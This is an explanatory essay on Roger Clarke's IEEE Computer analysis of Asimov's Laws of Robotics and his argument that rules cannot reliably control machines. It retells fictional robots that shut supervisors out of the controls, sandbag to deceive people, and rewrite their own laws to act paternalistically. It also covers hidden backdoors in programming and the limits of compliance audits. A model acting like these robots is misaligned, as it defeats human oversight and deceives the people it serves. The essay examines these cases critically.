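# Roger Clarke's analysis of Asimov's Laws of Robotics as a guide for information technology

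## Who is Roger Clarke, and what did he ask of Asimov's Laws?

The Laws of Robotics are rules that the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his stories. A robot must not harm people, must obey people, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. In December 1993 and January 1994, *IEEE Computer*, a magazine for computing professionals, published a two-part article about these rules by Roger Clarke, an Australian scholar of information systems and privacy policy. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) asked whether a set of rules could reliably control a machine, using more than forty years of Asimov's fiction as evidence. He concluded that rules could not, and spent much of the second part on what the people who design and run computer systems should do instead.

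### From commercial software to privacy and expert systems

Clarke worked in business computing before he wrote about robots. He spent 17 years in the industry in Sydney, London and Zürich before becoming an academic, according to *Roger Clarke's Personalia Page* (Clarke, 1995). From 1984 to 1995 he was a senior academic in information systems, the study of how organisations use computers, at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He gave the university's Department of Commerce as his affiliation in the first part of the Asimov article. His early work dealt with commercial application software, and he gradually widened it to the organisational, economic, legal and social sides of computing, according to his biographical page, *Roger Clarke* (2005).

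Much of his reputation comes from his work on privacy. In 1987 he joined the board of the newly founded Australian Privacy Foundation, a campaigning body, and published a paper on the Australia Card, a proposed national identity scheme. In 1988 he published an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, on "dataveillance", the surveillance of people through data about them. In 2009 he received the second Australian Privacy Medal ever awarded, according to UNSW's *Dr Roger Clarke*.

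Before 1993, Clarke's closest work to robotics was a group of papers on expert systems. An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as a set of if-then rules and applies them to a case, such as deciding whether someone qualifies for credit. A 1988 paper dealt with the legal aspects of the technology, and a 1989 paper dealt with property rights in it. In a third, Clarke (1989) described the risk factors for businesses and advised most managers to evaluate the economics of a proposed system beforehand. He also wrote in 1989 about who would be liable for software errors under a product liability law then proposed in Australia. He returned to liability and risk in the Asimov article.

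Clarke's consultancy and research have involved many assessments of AI tools, but in *Contributions in the 'Artifical Intelligence' (AI) Space* (2025), he writes of the field that he has "not been a practitioner in any aspect of it". This shows in his article on Asimov's Laws, which contains no algorithm and no experiment on a working robot. In it, he examines a design and asks what would happen to the people around it. Today he runs Xamax Consultancy, his own firm in Canberra, and is a Visiting Professorial Fellow associated with the law faculty of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and a Visiting Professor in Computing at the ANU.

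### The four laws

When Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940, at the age of 20, the genre had a stock plot in which a robot destroys its maker. The word "robot" had reached English through a version of that plot, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which manufactured workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Asimov was tired of the plot and, in a remark that Clarke quotes, described his own robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He gave them the laws as a safeguard, like those that engineers fit to other dangerous machines.

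They date from a conversation in December 1940 between Asimov and John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding*, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. Each man gave the other some of the credit. Asimov said that Campbell had formulated the laws, while Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's earliest robot stories. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three appeared together in "Runaround" in March 1942. Clarke calls them the 1940 laws, after the year of their invention. In order of priority, they are:

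1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it let one come to harm "through inaction".
2. It "must obey orders given it by human beings", unless obedience would break the First Law.
3. It "must protect its own existence", so long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

The Second Law makes robots the slaves of humans, as Clarke puts it, but the First Law ranks above it, so a robot must refuse an order to hurt someone. It must also stop a task if continuing would injure a person. Nobody can use it as a tool or accomplice in battery, murder, self-mutilation or suicide. The First Law's clause about inaction requires a robot to step in when a person would otherwise come to harm.

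The Second Law covers orders from any human being. It gives a robot's owner no special standing, and one person may countermand another's orders.

The Third Law gives the robot something like a survival instinct. Clarke takes it to mean that a robot will try to avoid accidental destruction and will defend itself against attack by other robots or humans. If the only defence against a human attacker would injure them, the First Law forbids it and the robot has to accept its own destruction. To defend itself within the Laws, the robot would need to be fast and dexterous enough to fend the person off without hurting them.

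As worded, Asimov's Laws seem to require a robot to destroy itself when a human orders it to, because obedience outranks survival. Clarke distinguishes three orders a robot might receive: not to resist its destruction, to cause it, and to dismantle itself. He thinks the Second Law appears to require the robot to obey all three, though the last only "within the limits of paradox", since a robot taking itself apart will at some point be unable to continue. However, the robot need not obey if its destruction would harm a human, and it is generally free to ask for clarification of the order.

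The later novels make this less clear. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), a character explains that on worlds other than Earth the Third Law is stronger relative to the Second, so a robot would question an order to destroy itself and obey only for a truly legitimate reason. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), a character who wants a robot dismantled at once implies that the normal course is to go through the courts first. Neither idea follows from the text of the laws. Clarke attributes such inconsistencies to the laws' purpose, which was to keep a series of stories going. Asimov acknowledged this purpose, writing that he was relieved that it always seemed possible "to think up a new angle" out of the laws' 61 words.

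In *Robots and Empire*, Asimov also added a fourth rule, the Zeroth Law, and ranked it above the other three. The law, which a robot states in the novel, is that a robot "may not injure humanity" or, "through inaction, allow humanity to come to ...". Asimov had hinted at the idea in "The Evitable Conflict", a 1950 story about machines that manage the world's economy. Without the Zeroth Law, a strict reading of the First Law would require a robot to protect one person even if doing so put the survival of the whole species at risk. Asimov amended the lower laws to match, so the First Law now has an exception for cases where following it would violate the Zeroth. A robot may therefore harm an individual if it judges that humanity's safety requires it.

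### Fiction as a thought experiment

All four are built-in laws, which are part of the machine and which it applies to its own actions. People can break the law and take the consequences, but Asimov's robots are physically unable to disobey because the laws are in the circuitry of their "positronic" brains (an invented technology), and it should not even occur to them to try.

Clarke read Asimov's robot stories as a "gedankenexperiment", the German word for a thought experiment, which he defined as "an exercise in thinking through the ramifications of a design". The design is the set of laws, and each story shows what happens when a robot with those laws faces a particular situation. In Clarke's reading, Asimov wanted rules that would reliably control semi-autonomous machines, which do part of their work without a human directing each step. Clarke asked whether anyone is likely to achieve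 this outside fiction, or whether it is even possible. For the stories, the question is whether they vindicate the laws by showing that people can responsibly use powerful and somewhat intelligent machines that follow these rules.

To answer this question, Clarke grouped Asimov's stories by problem rather than by date, so he discusses a short story from the 1940s alongside a novel from the 1980s if both raise the same difficulty. For example, his discussion of ambiguous words draws on "Liar!" (1941), "Evidence" (1946), *The Caves of Steel* (1954), "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) and *Robots and Empire* (1985). Readers who follow the stories by date see Asimov refining an idea, but this grouping also helps them see that a recurring fault lies in the rules, when in a single story it might look like a clever plot.

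Fiction can prove less here than an experiment can. Asimov needed things to go wrong, since a robot that follows its orders without incident makes a dull story, so the stories don't show how often such failures would occur in practice. They are better evidence that a kind of failure is possible. The stories also favor the laws in one respect, because they usually assume that a rule like "do not harm people" has already been built into the machine and works reliably. Real engineers would have to achieve that first. Most of the trouble in the stories arises while the laws are working as designed, which makes it harder to blame on poor workmanship.

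Clarke conceded that analysing the laws "may seem unfair to Asimov", but argued that their influence had spread beyond fiction. He cited Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1958. Engelberger traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager, and later invited Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual. Clarke believed that practising roboticists and software developers had absorbed the laws, perhaps without noticing, and that the laws were influencing how the field developed. He offered no survey to support this, and Engelberger's case shows enthusiasm for Asimov's robots more than reliance on the laws.

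### Why it concerned people who built no robots

Clarke's stronger reason concerns what counts as a robot. He started from a standard engineering definition, a "reprogrammable multifunctional device" that moves material to perform various tasks, and drew three elements from it. The first is programmability, which makes a robot a computer because a designer can combine its computing functions as desired. The second is mechanical capability, which makes it a machine as well because it can act on its surroundings. The third is flexibility, since it can run a range of programs and handle materials in various ways.

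A robot in this sense need not look human or even have a single body. Clarke expected that many robots would have their main processing and memory somewhere safe and stable, communicating with sensors and moving parts at the work site. Once the parts can be in different places, the line between a robot and a large computer system starts to look arbitrary. On his account, robotics adds behaviour that is more complex and continues for longer without human involvement.

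Much of the technology of 1993 met that standard. Clarke named control systems for chemical processes and air conditioning, which already acted "directly and powerfully on their environments", as well as computer-integrated manufacturing, just-in-time logistics (where supplies arrive only when needed) and automated warehouses. Programmers who had never worked on a robot arm might therefore be responsible for machines that could hurt someone. Clarke wrote that many modern computer systems were "arguably robotic in nature already" and that somebody had to manage their impact now.

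Clarke also took a broad view of harm. A robotic system might injure people, damage their property or reputation, or cause them economic harm, either by accident or because a human had ordered it. Workers could suffer indirectly as machines changed or took over their jobs, and Clarke thought that being replaced might damage their self-respect. He weighed these harms against the gains in reliability, accuracy and speed, and the chance to spare people from dull work and from dangerous places such as furnaces, deep water and areas of high radiation.

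Clarke also included ordinary data processing, arguing that such systems had become so embedded in organisations that junior staff could hardly question a machine's conclusions. That stretches his own definition, because a payroll or credit program moves nothing and affects people only through the employees who act on its output. Such a program resembles a chemical plant's control system in the loss of human control, but not in mechanical capability. His later definitions are tighter. Clarke (2014), in *What Drones Inherit from Their Ancestors*, counts a system as a robot if its interdependent parts both process data and act in the real world, which includes systems for water and electricity supply, road traffic management and air traffic control. Clarke (2019), in *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence*, keeps programmability and mechanical capability as the two foundations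 and says that a comprehensive design also needs sensors.

### How the article proceeds

The December 1993 part covers the history of the robot idea and the 1940 laws. It then sorts the difficulties under seven headings: ambiguous terms, the need for judgment, complexity, deadlock (where rules or orders of equal force cancel out and the robot cannot act usefully), auditing robots for compliance, robot autonomy, and adaptation to change.

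Clarke opens the January 1994 part with the Zeroth Law and asks whether the problems come from Asimov's wording or would arise with any set of laws for robots. He then observes that the robots in the stories do not behave as the published laws alone would predict. They seem to follow further rules that Asimov never listed, which Clarke writes out as an extended set. He then turns to his own profession, where he sees two possible uses for such laws. Engineers could try to embed them in machines, as Asimov imagined, or people could treat their content as design guidelines when they conceive, build, test, use and maintain a system. Clarke takes the second approach in the closing sections.

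## Why do the laws fail as controls on a machine?

Clarke's seven headings overlap because fixing one weakness often creates another. For example, a robot needs judgment to interpret a vague order, but a robot with judgment may decide not to obey.

### Ambiguous terms and the need for judgment

A built-in law depends on how the machine understands words, both those in the law and those in the orders people give. In "Risk" (1955), engineers put a robot at the controls of an experimental spaceship and order it to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". They have human strength in mind but don't specify how much force to use. The robot is much stronger than a human, so in following the order it bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism.

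Ambiguous words in the laws cause worse trouble. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. The term "human being" matters even more, since the First and Second Laws both depend on it. Clarke points out that a manufacturer could manipulate a robot's behaviour by defining humans by skin colour, height or accent. In *Robots and Empire*, the people of the planet Solaria have built robots that recognise only those with a Solarian accent as human, so the robots can attack visitors from other worlds without breaking the First Law.

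The two main robots in that novel settle on a biological definition, under which every member of *Homo sapiens* is human. The robots in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) reach a different answer. A manufacturer asks one of them to work out whose orders deserve obedience. It confers with a second robot, and they agree to judge by character and knowledge, regardless of bodily form. They conclude that, by this standard, they themselves are the humans best fit to give orders.

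A robot needs judgment whenever it has to interpret something. Clarke cites the computer scientists Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores for the view that a word's meaning depends partly on the context in which someone reads it, so a robot cannot just look it up. The robot must also decide how far to bend the laws, because almost any useful action carries some risk to a person. In "Robbie" (1940), a robot snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor without slowing down, and knocks the breath out of her. Read strictly, the First Law forbids both the blow and leaving her where she is. Robbie has to compare the two harms, but the law provides no way to do so.

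The comparison is easy in Robbie's case but much harder when a robot must weigh a probable minor injury to one person against a small chance of killing another, and the stories are inconsistent about what it should do. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world's economy may do a person minimal harm, but "only to save a greater number". A character in a later story defends counting lives on practical grounds, since a robot that stopped to assess everyone's talents and usefulness would be too slow to act. However, the First Law as written makes no exception for saving more people. It also does not distinguish an attacker from a victim, so a robot might protect an attacker by restraining a victim who fights back.

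A robot also needs judgment to handle orders, which may come from a child, a criminal, or a decent person who doesn't know what the order will lead to. Clarke adds the case of someone who threatens suicide unless the robot hurts a third person, where obeying and refusing both seem to end in harm. He attributes all these difficulties to the fact that the probabilities used in such decisions are mostly estimates. A human or a robot has to make those estimates, and a more exact formula would still need them.

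### Complexity and deadlock

Asimov's later novels add rules of thumb to deal with the need for judgment. In *The Robots of Dawn*, harm through action generally outweighs harm through inaction, and a robot should prefer truth to untruth if both would do about equal harm. The force of each law now varies with the robot's programming, its earlier orders, its experience and the circumstances. The robot also has to choose how fast to respond and how much strength to use when restraining somebody.

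Clarke thought that a person would need education, concentration and composure to follow the refined laws, and might find it easier to defer to the robot. The refined version loses much of the appeal of the original three laws, which are short enough that anyone can read them and know roughly what the machine will do.

Deadlock is the central problem of Asimov's "Runaround" (1942). Two men on Mercury need selenium to keep their life support running, so they send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. A danger near the pool could destroy the robot. Because Speedy was expensive, its makers had strengthened its Third Law, which requires it to protect itself, while the man who sent it had weakened the order by wording it casually. The order draws Speedy towards the pool and the Third Law drives it away, so it runs in circles where the two are equally strong.

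A firmer order would not have helped much, as an example with invented numbers shows (neither Asimov nor Clarke gives any figures). Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant force of 4, while the danger pushes it away with a force of 100/d², where d is its distance from the pool. At a distance of 10, the push is only 1, so the robot moves in. At 2, the push is 25, so it retreats. The forces balance when 100/d² = 4, so d = 5. This is true in every direction, so the points of balance form a circle.

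If the order's force rises to 16, the balance moves to where 100/d² = 16, so d = 2.5. An order four times as strong only halves the distance, and since the push grows without limit near the pool, no order of finite strength would get the robot there. The men in the story put down oxalic acid, which can destroy Speedy, to drive it back, but the robot only shifts to a new point of balance. Similarly, with the order at its original strength of 4, increasing the danger to 400/d² would move the circle out to d = 10.

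The First Law breaks the deadlock. One of the men, Powell, walks out into heat that will kill him unless Speedy rescues him. Protecting a human takes priority over both the order and the robot's own safety, so Speedy leaves the circle and saves him. An operator can hardly rely on a reset procedure that requires someone to risk their life.

Speedy gets stuck between the Second and Third Laws because the laws in its brain act as forces of varying strength. As worded, the Second Law outranks the Third, and a strict ranking would have kept Speedy moving. But it would also have let a casual remark send an expensive machine to its destruction. Strict ranking also fails when both demands fall under one law. Clarke's examples are two people in equal danger when the robot can save only one, and two people whose contradictory orders carry equal force.

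Real robots can get stuck in a similar way. A common method of steering them, the potential field, treats the goal as attracting the robot and obstacles as repelling it. Where these forces cancel out, the robot may freeze or move back and forth endlessly, as a course text from Runestone Academy explains using the example of a U-shaped obstacle. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, argued from a mathematical analysis that the method's main shortcomings are inherent in it. *An Artificial Potential Field Based Mobile Robot Navigation Method*, by Weerakoon, Ishii and Nassiraei, later presented a version designed to be free of deadlock. These robots avoid obstacles and don't weigh duties, so they support Asimov's mechanism but offer little evidence about ethical rules.

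Clarke suggested programming a robot to recognise a deadlock and then either choose arbitrarily or make some small change, such as moving a short distance, and reassess. The small change would not free the robot in the numerical example, because the order would make it move closer again from a distance of 6 and the danger would make it retreat again from 4. An arbitrary choice would work. When the advanced robots in *The Robots of Dawn* face two equally bad options, they pick one unpredictably and stick to it. Delay can also cause a deadlock, since a robot that keeps gathering information about an emergency may act too late.

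Clarke gives the example of an order to wait in Asimov's "Robot Dreams" (1986), where someone tells a robot not to move, speak or hear until it hears its name again. A human would assume the order had sensible limits and stop waiting if circumstances changed, but a robot might take it literally and shut down most of its functions. Asimov does not seem to have considered whether the laws still operate in that state. If they do not, Clarke observes, an attacker could disable a robotic security guard just by telling it to wait. The Second Law makes this easy because it covers orders from any human, including intruders. Even a guard whose First Law stayed active might stand by during a burglary in which nobody got hurt.

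### Audit, autonomy and adaptation

Unlike a novelist, a manufacturer would have to prove that every robot has the laws in its brain. "Little Lost Robot" (1947) shows how hard that might be. At a research station, people work for short periods in radiation that does them little harm, but robots keep rushing in to "rescue" them. The station therefore obtains robots whose First Law forbids them to injure a human but no longer requires them to prevent harm.

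A First Law that forbade robots to injure people, but did not require them to prevent harm, would permit killing. A robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, so letting go would not itself injure anyone. Once the weight was falling, gravity would cause the harm, and the robot would have no duty to intervene.

After an angry researcher tells one of these robots to get lost, it hides among 62 others that look identical. Interviews fail to identify it. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, finds it by placing herself in apparent danger behind rays that the other robots believe are deadly. Only the modified robot moves to save her, because its training at the station lets it recognise the rays as harmless. The test therefore detects a difference in training, not the missing half of the First Law. Calvin also knows that a modified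 robot is in the room, which an ordinary inspector would not know.

Clarke also warns that someone could deliberately hide a way around the laws in a robot's programming. Even if nobody tampers with the laws, they depend on accurate data. In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), several managers each secretly adjust a military computer's data or processing to make up for its faults. The director, unaware of this, mostly ignores the computer's output and trusts his own judgment.

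Robots may also take control and keep it. In "Reason" (1941), a robot on a space station that beams energy to the planets decides that the planets do not exist and that its two human supervisors are inferior, and it shuts them out of the control room. When a solar storm threatens to push the beam off course and burn populated areas, the robot holds it steady, better than the humans could have done. Clarke reads this as the First Law requiring the safer operator to keep the less safe ones away from the controls. The outcome is good, but the men had already failed to persuade the robot or remove it, so they could not have stopped it if it had been wrong.

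The First Law gives a robot grounds to disobey people, and the laws can also lead it to deceive them. The machines in "The Evitable Conflict" make mistakes on purpose. Clarke calls this "artificial stupidity" and explains it as a way to let humans believe they are still needed. That reading is rather generous, because in the story the mistakes harm people linked to a movement that opposes the machines.

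Under his last heading, adaptation, Clarke argues that as technology changes, old models with old faults will stay in use alongside new ones. Asimov's manufacturer handles this by leasing its robots and withdrawing them after 25 years at most. Modifying them would be harder. Clarke judged from some fifty years of software maintenance that changing an existing program to do something new is at least ten times harder than writing a new one. He also expected the Third Law to make robots resist being scrapped, but this point seems weaker because a human order outranks that law.

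Values also change. The laws do not protect animals, plants or intelligent extraterrestrials, and a later culture might want them to. Clarke thought that most of a machine's values would be implicit, with their effects scattered across the system, so engineers could not replace them by swapping one module. In an extreme case from Asimov's fiction, a roboticist in *The Caves of Steel* (1954) believes that building a robot brain without the laws would take a century of work on the basic theory, because all later work has been built around them.

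### How the Zeroth Law makes matters worse

The Zeroth Law fills a real gap in the First, but Clarke argued that it makes the other weaknesses worse.

A robot can see an injured person, but humanity is an abstraction. It may mean all individual humans or a whole that is more than those individuals, and Asimov uses both senses. When a robot states the new law in *Robots and Empire*, a human roboticist asks whether it can point to humanity. The robot answers that it can detect the hum of mental activity from Earth's population, and that one might imagine the same for the whole galaxy. Only a telepathic robot could give that answer, and detecting a hum would not let it work out whether a particular policy will do harm a century from now.

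Harm is also difficult to estimate. A robot in the novel complains that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, while the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke notes that harm to individuals involves probabilities too, as earlier stories had shown, but agrees that harm to large groups is far harder to estimate. Asimov came to a similar view in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), where a robot that has tried to live by the Zeroth Law admits, "In practice, we could never decide."

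The robots adopt the Zeroth Law without any human programming it into them, because they judge themselves more capable than anyone else of dealing with the problem. They notice that people can change what the First Law means by changing its definitions, and begin to wonder whether they too might modify the laws. Under the Three Laws, a robot could refuse an order so as to prevent harm to particular people. With the Zeroth Law, it can also refuse because of a forecast about the whole species, which the person giving the order has little chance of checking.

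Clarke saw paternalism as the likely result. A telepathic robot could make people forget that it reads minds because it believes the knowledge would harm them. By the end of the novel, the robots decide that choosing between humans is not enough and that "we must be able to shape". They could take charge without force, while people grew comfortable and stopped striving. Clarke acknowledged that Asimov does not present this as inevitable.

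The robots' use of the law supports his concern. One of them, Giskard, stops a roboticist who plans to make Earth radioactive within years, but lets his accomplice do it more slowly, over many decades. Giskard makes this decision alone, believing that humanity will benefit from having to leave Earth. It is not certain that it has chosen rightly, and the strain destroys its brain.

Clarke goes further and says that the robots eventually define only themselves as human. The evidence for this is weaker, because the robots that rank themselves above ordinary humans appear in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", a story that does not fit the future history of Asimov's novels. Clarke groups the stories by problem, and so combines robots that Asimov never put in the same world.

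### How much can fiction prove?

A larger problem with the method is that Asimov needed things to go wrong, so his stories are selected for failure and cannot show which of the seven weaknesses would do the most damage. He could also adjust a robot to suit the plot, as he did when he gave Speedy an unusually strong Third Law.

However, Clarke was asking whether rules can control a machine reliably, so even one kind of failure matters if it could also happen outside a story. One way to check is to remove the invented technology from the story and see whether the failure could still happen.

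Some of the failures then disappear. Speedy's circling depends on the laws acting as forces and on how strong its makers made them. The white lies in "Liar!", at least as Asimov wrote them, depend on telepathy, as do the memory-wiping and the hum of humanity. The robot guard's failure depends on the Second Law giving a stranger's order the same standing as an owner's, which a designer could change by restricting who may give orders. Deadlock in general looks like the most manageable of the seven, since a designer can add a tie-breaking rule, although the robot's choice then becomes arbitrary.

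The problems of ambiguity and judgment remain, because any designer who builds in a rule against harming humans must decide what counts as harm and who counts as human, and must let the machine act on uncertain estimates. Each exception that makes the rule more sensible also makes the machine more complex and harder to predict. Even without a robot religion, autonomy remains a milder problem, because a machine that may refuse unsafe orders will sometimes refuse when the human is right.

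Clarke's case for the last two problems, audit and adaptation, relies least on Asimov's stories, because engineers face both in real systems. For adaptation, he drew on decades of software maintenance. For audit, he cited military computing, where he thought it was impossible to devise effective compliance tests for complex systems that must work in hostile conditions.

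## Can more laws repair them, and what did Clarke recommend instead?

The robots in Asimov's stories behave more sensibly than the Three Laws require. For example, they do their jobs when nobody is giving them orders, and they take instructions from other robots. Clarke's extended set of laws spells out the unstated rules the robots seem to follow.

### The rules Asimov left out

The extended set has seven laws. In paraphrase, they are:

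- Meta-Law: a robot may act only while the laws govern its actions.
- Law Zero: it may not injure humanity, or let humanity come to harm by doing nothing.
- Law One: it may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing, unless this would break a higher law.
- Law Two: it must obey human beings and, after them, superordinate robots (robots in charge of other robots), unless an order conflicts with a higher law.
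- Law Three: it must protect a superordinate robot and, after that, itself, so long as no higher law forbids this.
- Law Four: it must perform its programmed duties, unless a higher law conflicts with them.
- Procreation Law: it may not help to design or make a robot unless the laws will govern the new robot too.

Laws Zero and One are Asimov's own and keep their defects. The Meta-Law fills a gap in the Three Laws. A character in Asimov's first robot story says that a robot would stop working long before a fault could alter its First Law, but the Three Laws don't ensure this. The robot would need a controller, which Clarke likened to a conscience, that sits above all its other functions and responds to any possible breach by reporting it or shutting the robot down. He thought this might strain the technology, the science behind it and perhaps logic itself, since the robot would be applying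 a rule about its own rules. He also took it as a sign that nobody can fully automate a robot's behaviour, because someone outside the robot has to design and maintain it.

The additions to Laws Two and Three deal with robots in large numbers. Asimov wrote his laws for how robots deal with people, but in several stories one robot supervises others. Under the original laws, this works only if a human orders each subordinate to obey the overseer, and it is unclear how far that order extends. The additions also require a robot to protect its overseer, because a robot that relies on its overseer has to keep it working and may need to sacrifice itself to do so.

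The Third Law, which tells a robot to protect its own existence, also needed clarifying. In "The Bicentennial Man", a robot achieves humanity by ending its own life despite this law. Clarke suggested either reading "protect" to cover every threat, including the robot itself, or changing the wording to rule out self-inflicted harm.

Law Four spares people from instructing their robots continually. Clarke included the Procreation Law because he expected robots to design and build other robots. Human manufacturers would need an ordinary statute forbidding them to make a robot without the laws. Clarke says the Procreation Law stops robots from doing anything that could leave any robot outside the laws, but its wording covers only design and manufacture, so a robot could still tamper with one that already exists.

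Even a complete list of laws depends on what the robot knows. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a character describes a murder in which one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another, unaware, serves it. Neither knowingly harms anyone. The character complains that roboticists have misled the public by leaving the words "to its knowledge" out of the First Law. In "Lenny" (1958), a robot with a damaged mind breaks a man's arm while fending off a pretend attack, because it cannot know that the bone will break. Clarke argues that laws can control a robot only as part of a system that also includes adequate senses and reasoning.

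### Two orders in a warehouse

In a made-up case under the extended set, a warehouse robot is moving pallets, its programmed duty under Law Four. Its overseer, a superordinate robot, tells it to wait at the end of an aisle, while a delivery driver standing nearby tells it to go ahead. Both orders take priority over Law Four, and Law Two ranks human orders above those from superordinate robots, so the robot drives into the aisle.

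Suppose the overseer gave its order because it had seen someone kneeling there. Law One should stop the robot, but the robot hasn't seen the person. The overseer could explain the order, but the robot would then have to judge whether the report was accurate and how likely a collision was, so the extra laws have brought back the need for judgment.

Alternatively, suppose the aisle is empty and the overseer was relaying an order from the warehouse manager. Two humans disagree, and the laws give a manager no more authority than a driver. The extended set doesn't settle whether a human's order keeps its priority when a robot relays it. If it does, the robot receiving both orders must treat them as equal and may deadlock. Otherwise, any visitor can overrule the manager's relayed order by speaking to the robot directly.

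Ranking people by role would settle this case, but somebody would have to assign the roles and keep them up to date, and the robot would have to recognise who was speaking. Clarke saw that the command structure would need more rules. Overseers might report to higher overseers, and he thought even the most senior should be subject to review and override, as the branches of a government check one another. He therefore favoured a "lattice" of checks over a simple tree, though he allowed that human arrangements might not suit robots. A lattice guards against a faulty overseer but also gives a robot more sources of conflicting orders.

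### What the verdict rules out

Clarke offered the extended set as a warning. The extra laws were easy to write, but the need for them showed how much the original three had left out. He said that even the longer list would not always produce appropriate behaviour, and that its added complexity would worsen the old problems and create new ones. A real set of laws would have to rest on ethics as well as engineering, so people would have to negotiate it politically. He expected this to produce "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could turn into a specification.

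Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove Asimov's original premise. He wrote that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with rules, whoever writes them.

The word "reliably" limits this claim. A rule that sometimes fails can still prevent a lot of harm. For example, a switch that cuts the power to a robot arm when someone opens its cage gate won't protect a worker who is already inside when the gate closes, but it will prevent other injuries. Nothing in Clarke's verdict counts against fitting one. He asks for controls to keep "intrinsic laws, if any" operational at all times, which would make little sense if he thought built-in laws were useless. The verdict also covers only rules on their own, not how well a machine with imperfect rules might do under human supervision, with regular audits and a legally responsible owner.

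In another respect, Clarke claims more in this verdict than his evidence supports. The verdict covers any set of rules, but he had examined only Asimov's two versions and his own extension of them, all of which begin with the same ambiguous ban on harm. Elsewhere in the article he makes a more careful claim that fits the evidence better, writing that some of the weaknesses are "probably inherent in any set of laws".

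### The laws as advice to people

Clarke instead recommended using the content of the laws as design guidelines. "Do not harm people" is still ambiguous to an engineer, but an engineer can ask who might be affected, consult them, and answer in court for the result.

Clarke contrasted the Three Laws, which do not favour a robot's owner, with ordinary computing projects, where the organisation that owns a system shapes it for its own benefit. Organisations had begun to involve users, but they justified this on the grounds that it improved their return on investment, and other people affected by the systems had even less say. He wanted professional bodies to take up the question, and expected legislatures would eventually have to enforce any resulting standards. For large projects, he pointed to a procedure used for major industrial works, in which nobody commits to the project until the public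 has discussed an independent impact statement.

Clarke also wanted designers to treat people as part of the system. Programmers still tended to think of a computer as a closed box, although its results depended on an operator reading a dial correctly or a manager interpreting a printout. The setting in which a system operated could also change. For example, a criminal justice system designed around punishment might have to serve a society that had come to prefer redemption.

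Clarke warned against several habits of thought that he called imperatives. The technological imperative is to do whatever is possible, and the economic imperative is to do whatever can be done more efficiently. The marketing imperative is to meet any demand that customers will pay for, and the "information imperative" is to collect data for administrative efficiency. He thought it "inexcusable" for professionals to follow these blindly when their technology could change so much.

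Clarke's most practical test for whether to automate a decision is whether it is structured, meaning that a known procedure can settle it from well-defined data. He considered most structured decisions candidates for automation, subject to cost and risk. Giving a machine any other kind "invites errors and mishaps". When a decision is only partly structured, the machine can gather data and model the options while a person decides. More decisions become structured as knowledge advances, but some can stop being so. For example, a family of viruses might mutate so quickly that a diagnostic program's data, and even its logic, became dangerously out of date.

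Clarke gave two main reasons for leaving the remaining decisions to people. One is that trained humans may make fewer serious mistakes, because common sense tells them when the usual approach doesn't apply. In *The Naked Sun*, household robots clear away the evidence of a murder because nobody thought to order them to leave it. The other reason, which Clarke admits isn't rational, is that people would rather suffer from the mistake of "an understandably incompetent human" than from that of "a mysteriously incompetent machine". Better machines would weaken the first reason but not necessarily the second. In the meantime, he wanted systems that kept users exercising their own expertise and did not present their output with unwarranted authority.

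For the remaining risks, Clarke recommended two layers of control. The first would check that designers and operators were following the guidelines and that any built-in laws were working, and the second would audit the first. He also wanted the law to settle in advance who was liable for harm, so that everyone involved would take care. In most of Asimov's stories the manufacturer still owns the robots, which makes responsibility fairly easy to assign. In most real jurisdictions, however, an injured person faced uncertainty, high costs and long delays.

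Finally, Clarke called on the computing profession to revise its codes of ethics, which generally overlooked what computer-controlled machines could do. He wrote that such codes mostly record standards practitioners already hold informally. They are therefore a weak restraint on an employer who is in a hurry. Much of his later writing on AI deals with enforcement.

### Complementary intelligence, from 1994 to 2026

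In 1994, Clarke set "complementary intelligence" as the goal, with people and machines each doing what they do best, and dismissed artificial intelligence as an unneeded "chimera". He then turned to related subjects, and his own list of his AI writings includes a 2005 paper on hybrids of humans and machines, a series on drones from 2014 to 2016, and guidelines for data analytics in 2018. He developed the idea of complementary intelligence most fully in *The Re-Conception of AI* (2023).

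Clarke argues that AI has had the wrong aim since researchers named the field in 1955. They wanted to simulate human intelligence, but the world already has eight billion human intelligences and gains little from copying them. He recommends that designers build "complementary artefact intelligence", which differs from human intelligence in useful ways. Combined with a person's abilities, it becomes "augmented intelligence", and with machinery that acts on the world, it becomes "augmented capability". One of his examples is a system for assessing the severity of pneumonia in COVID-19 patients, whose designers meant it to support radiologists without replacing them.

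Clarke also changed his test for automation, which now uses a scale of six levels of autonomy. At the first three, a person decides with the machine's help. At levels four and five, the machine takes the lead and a person has a limited chance to influence the outcome. At level six, nobody can control what the machine does. Where a decision involves uncertainty or conflicting values, he would either avoid AI that cannot explain its reasoning or limit it to level one, where it analyses options. He accepts other uses only if sceptical people check its output, with safeguards in place and someone liable if they fail.

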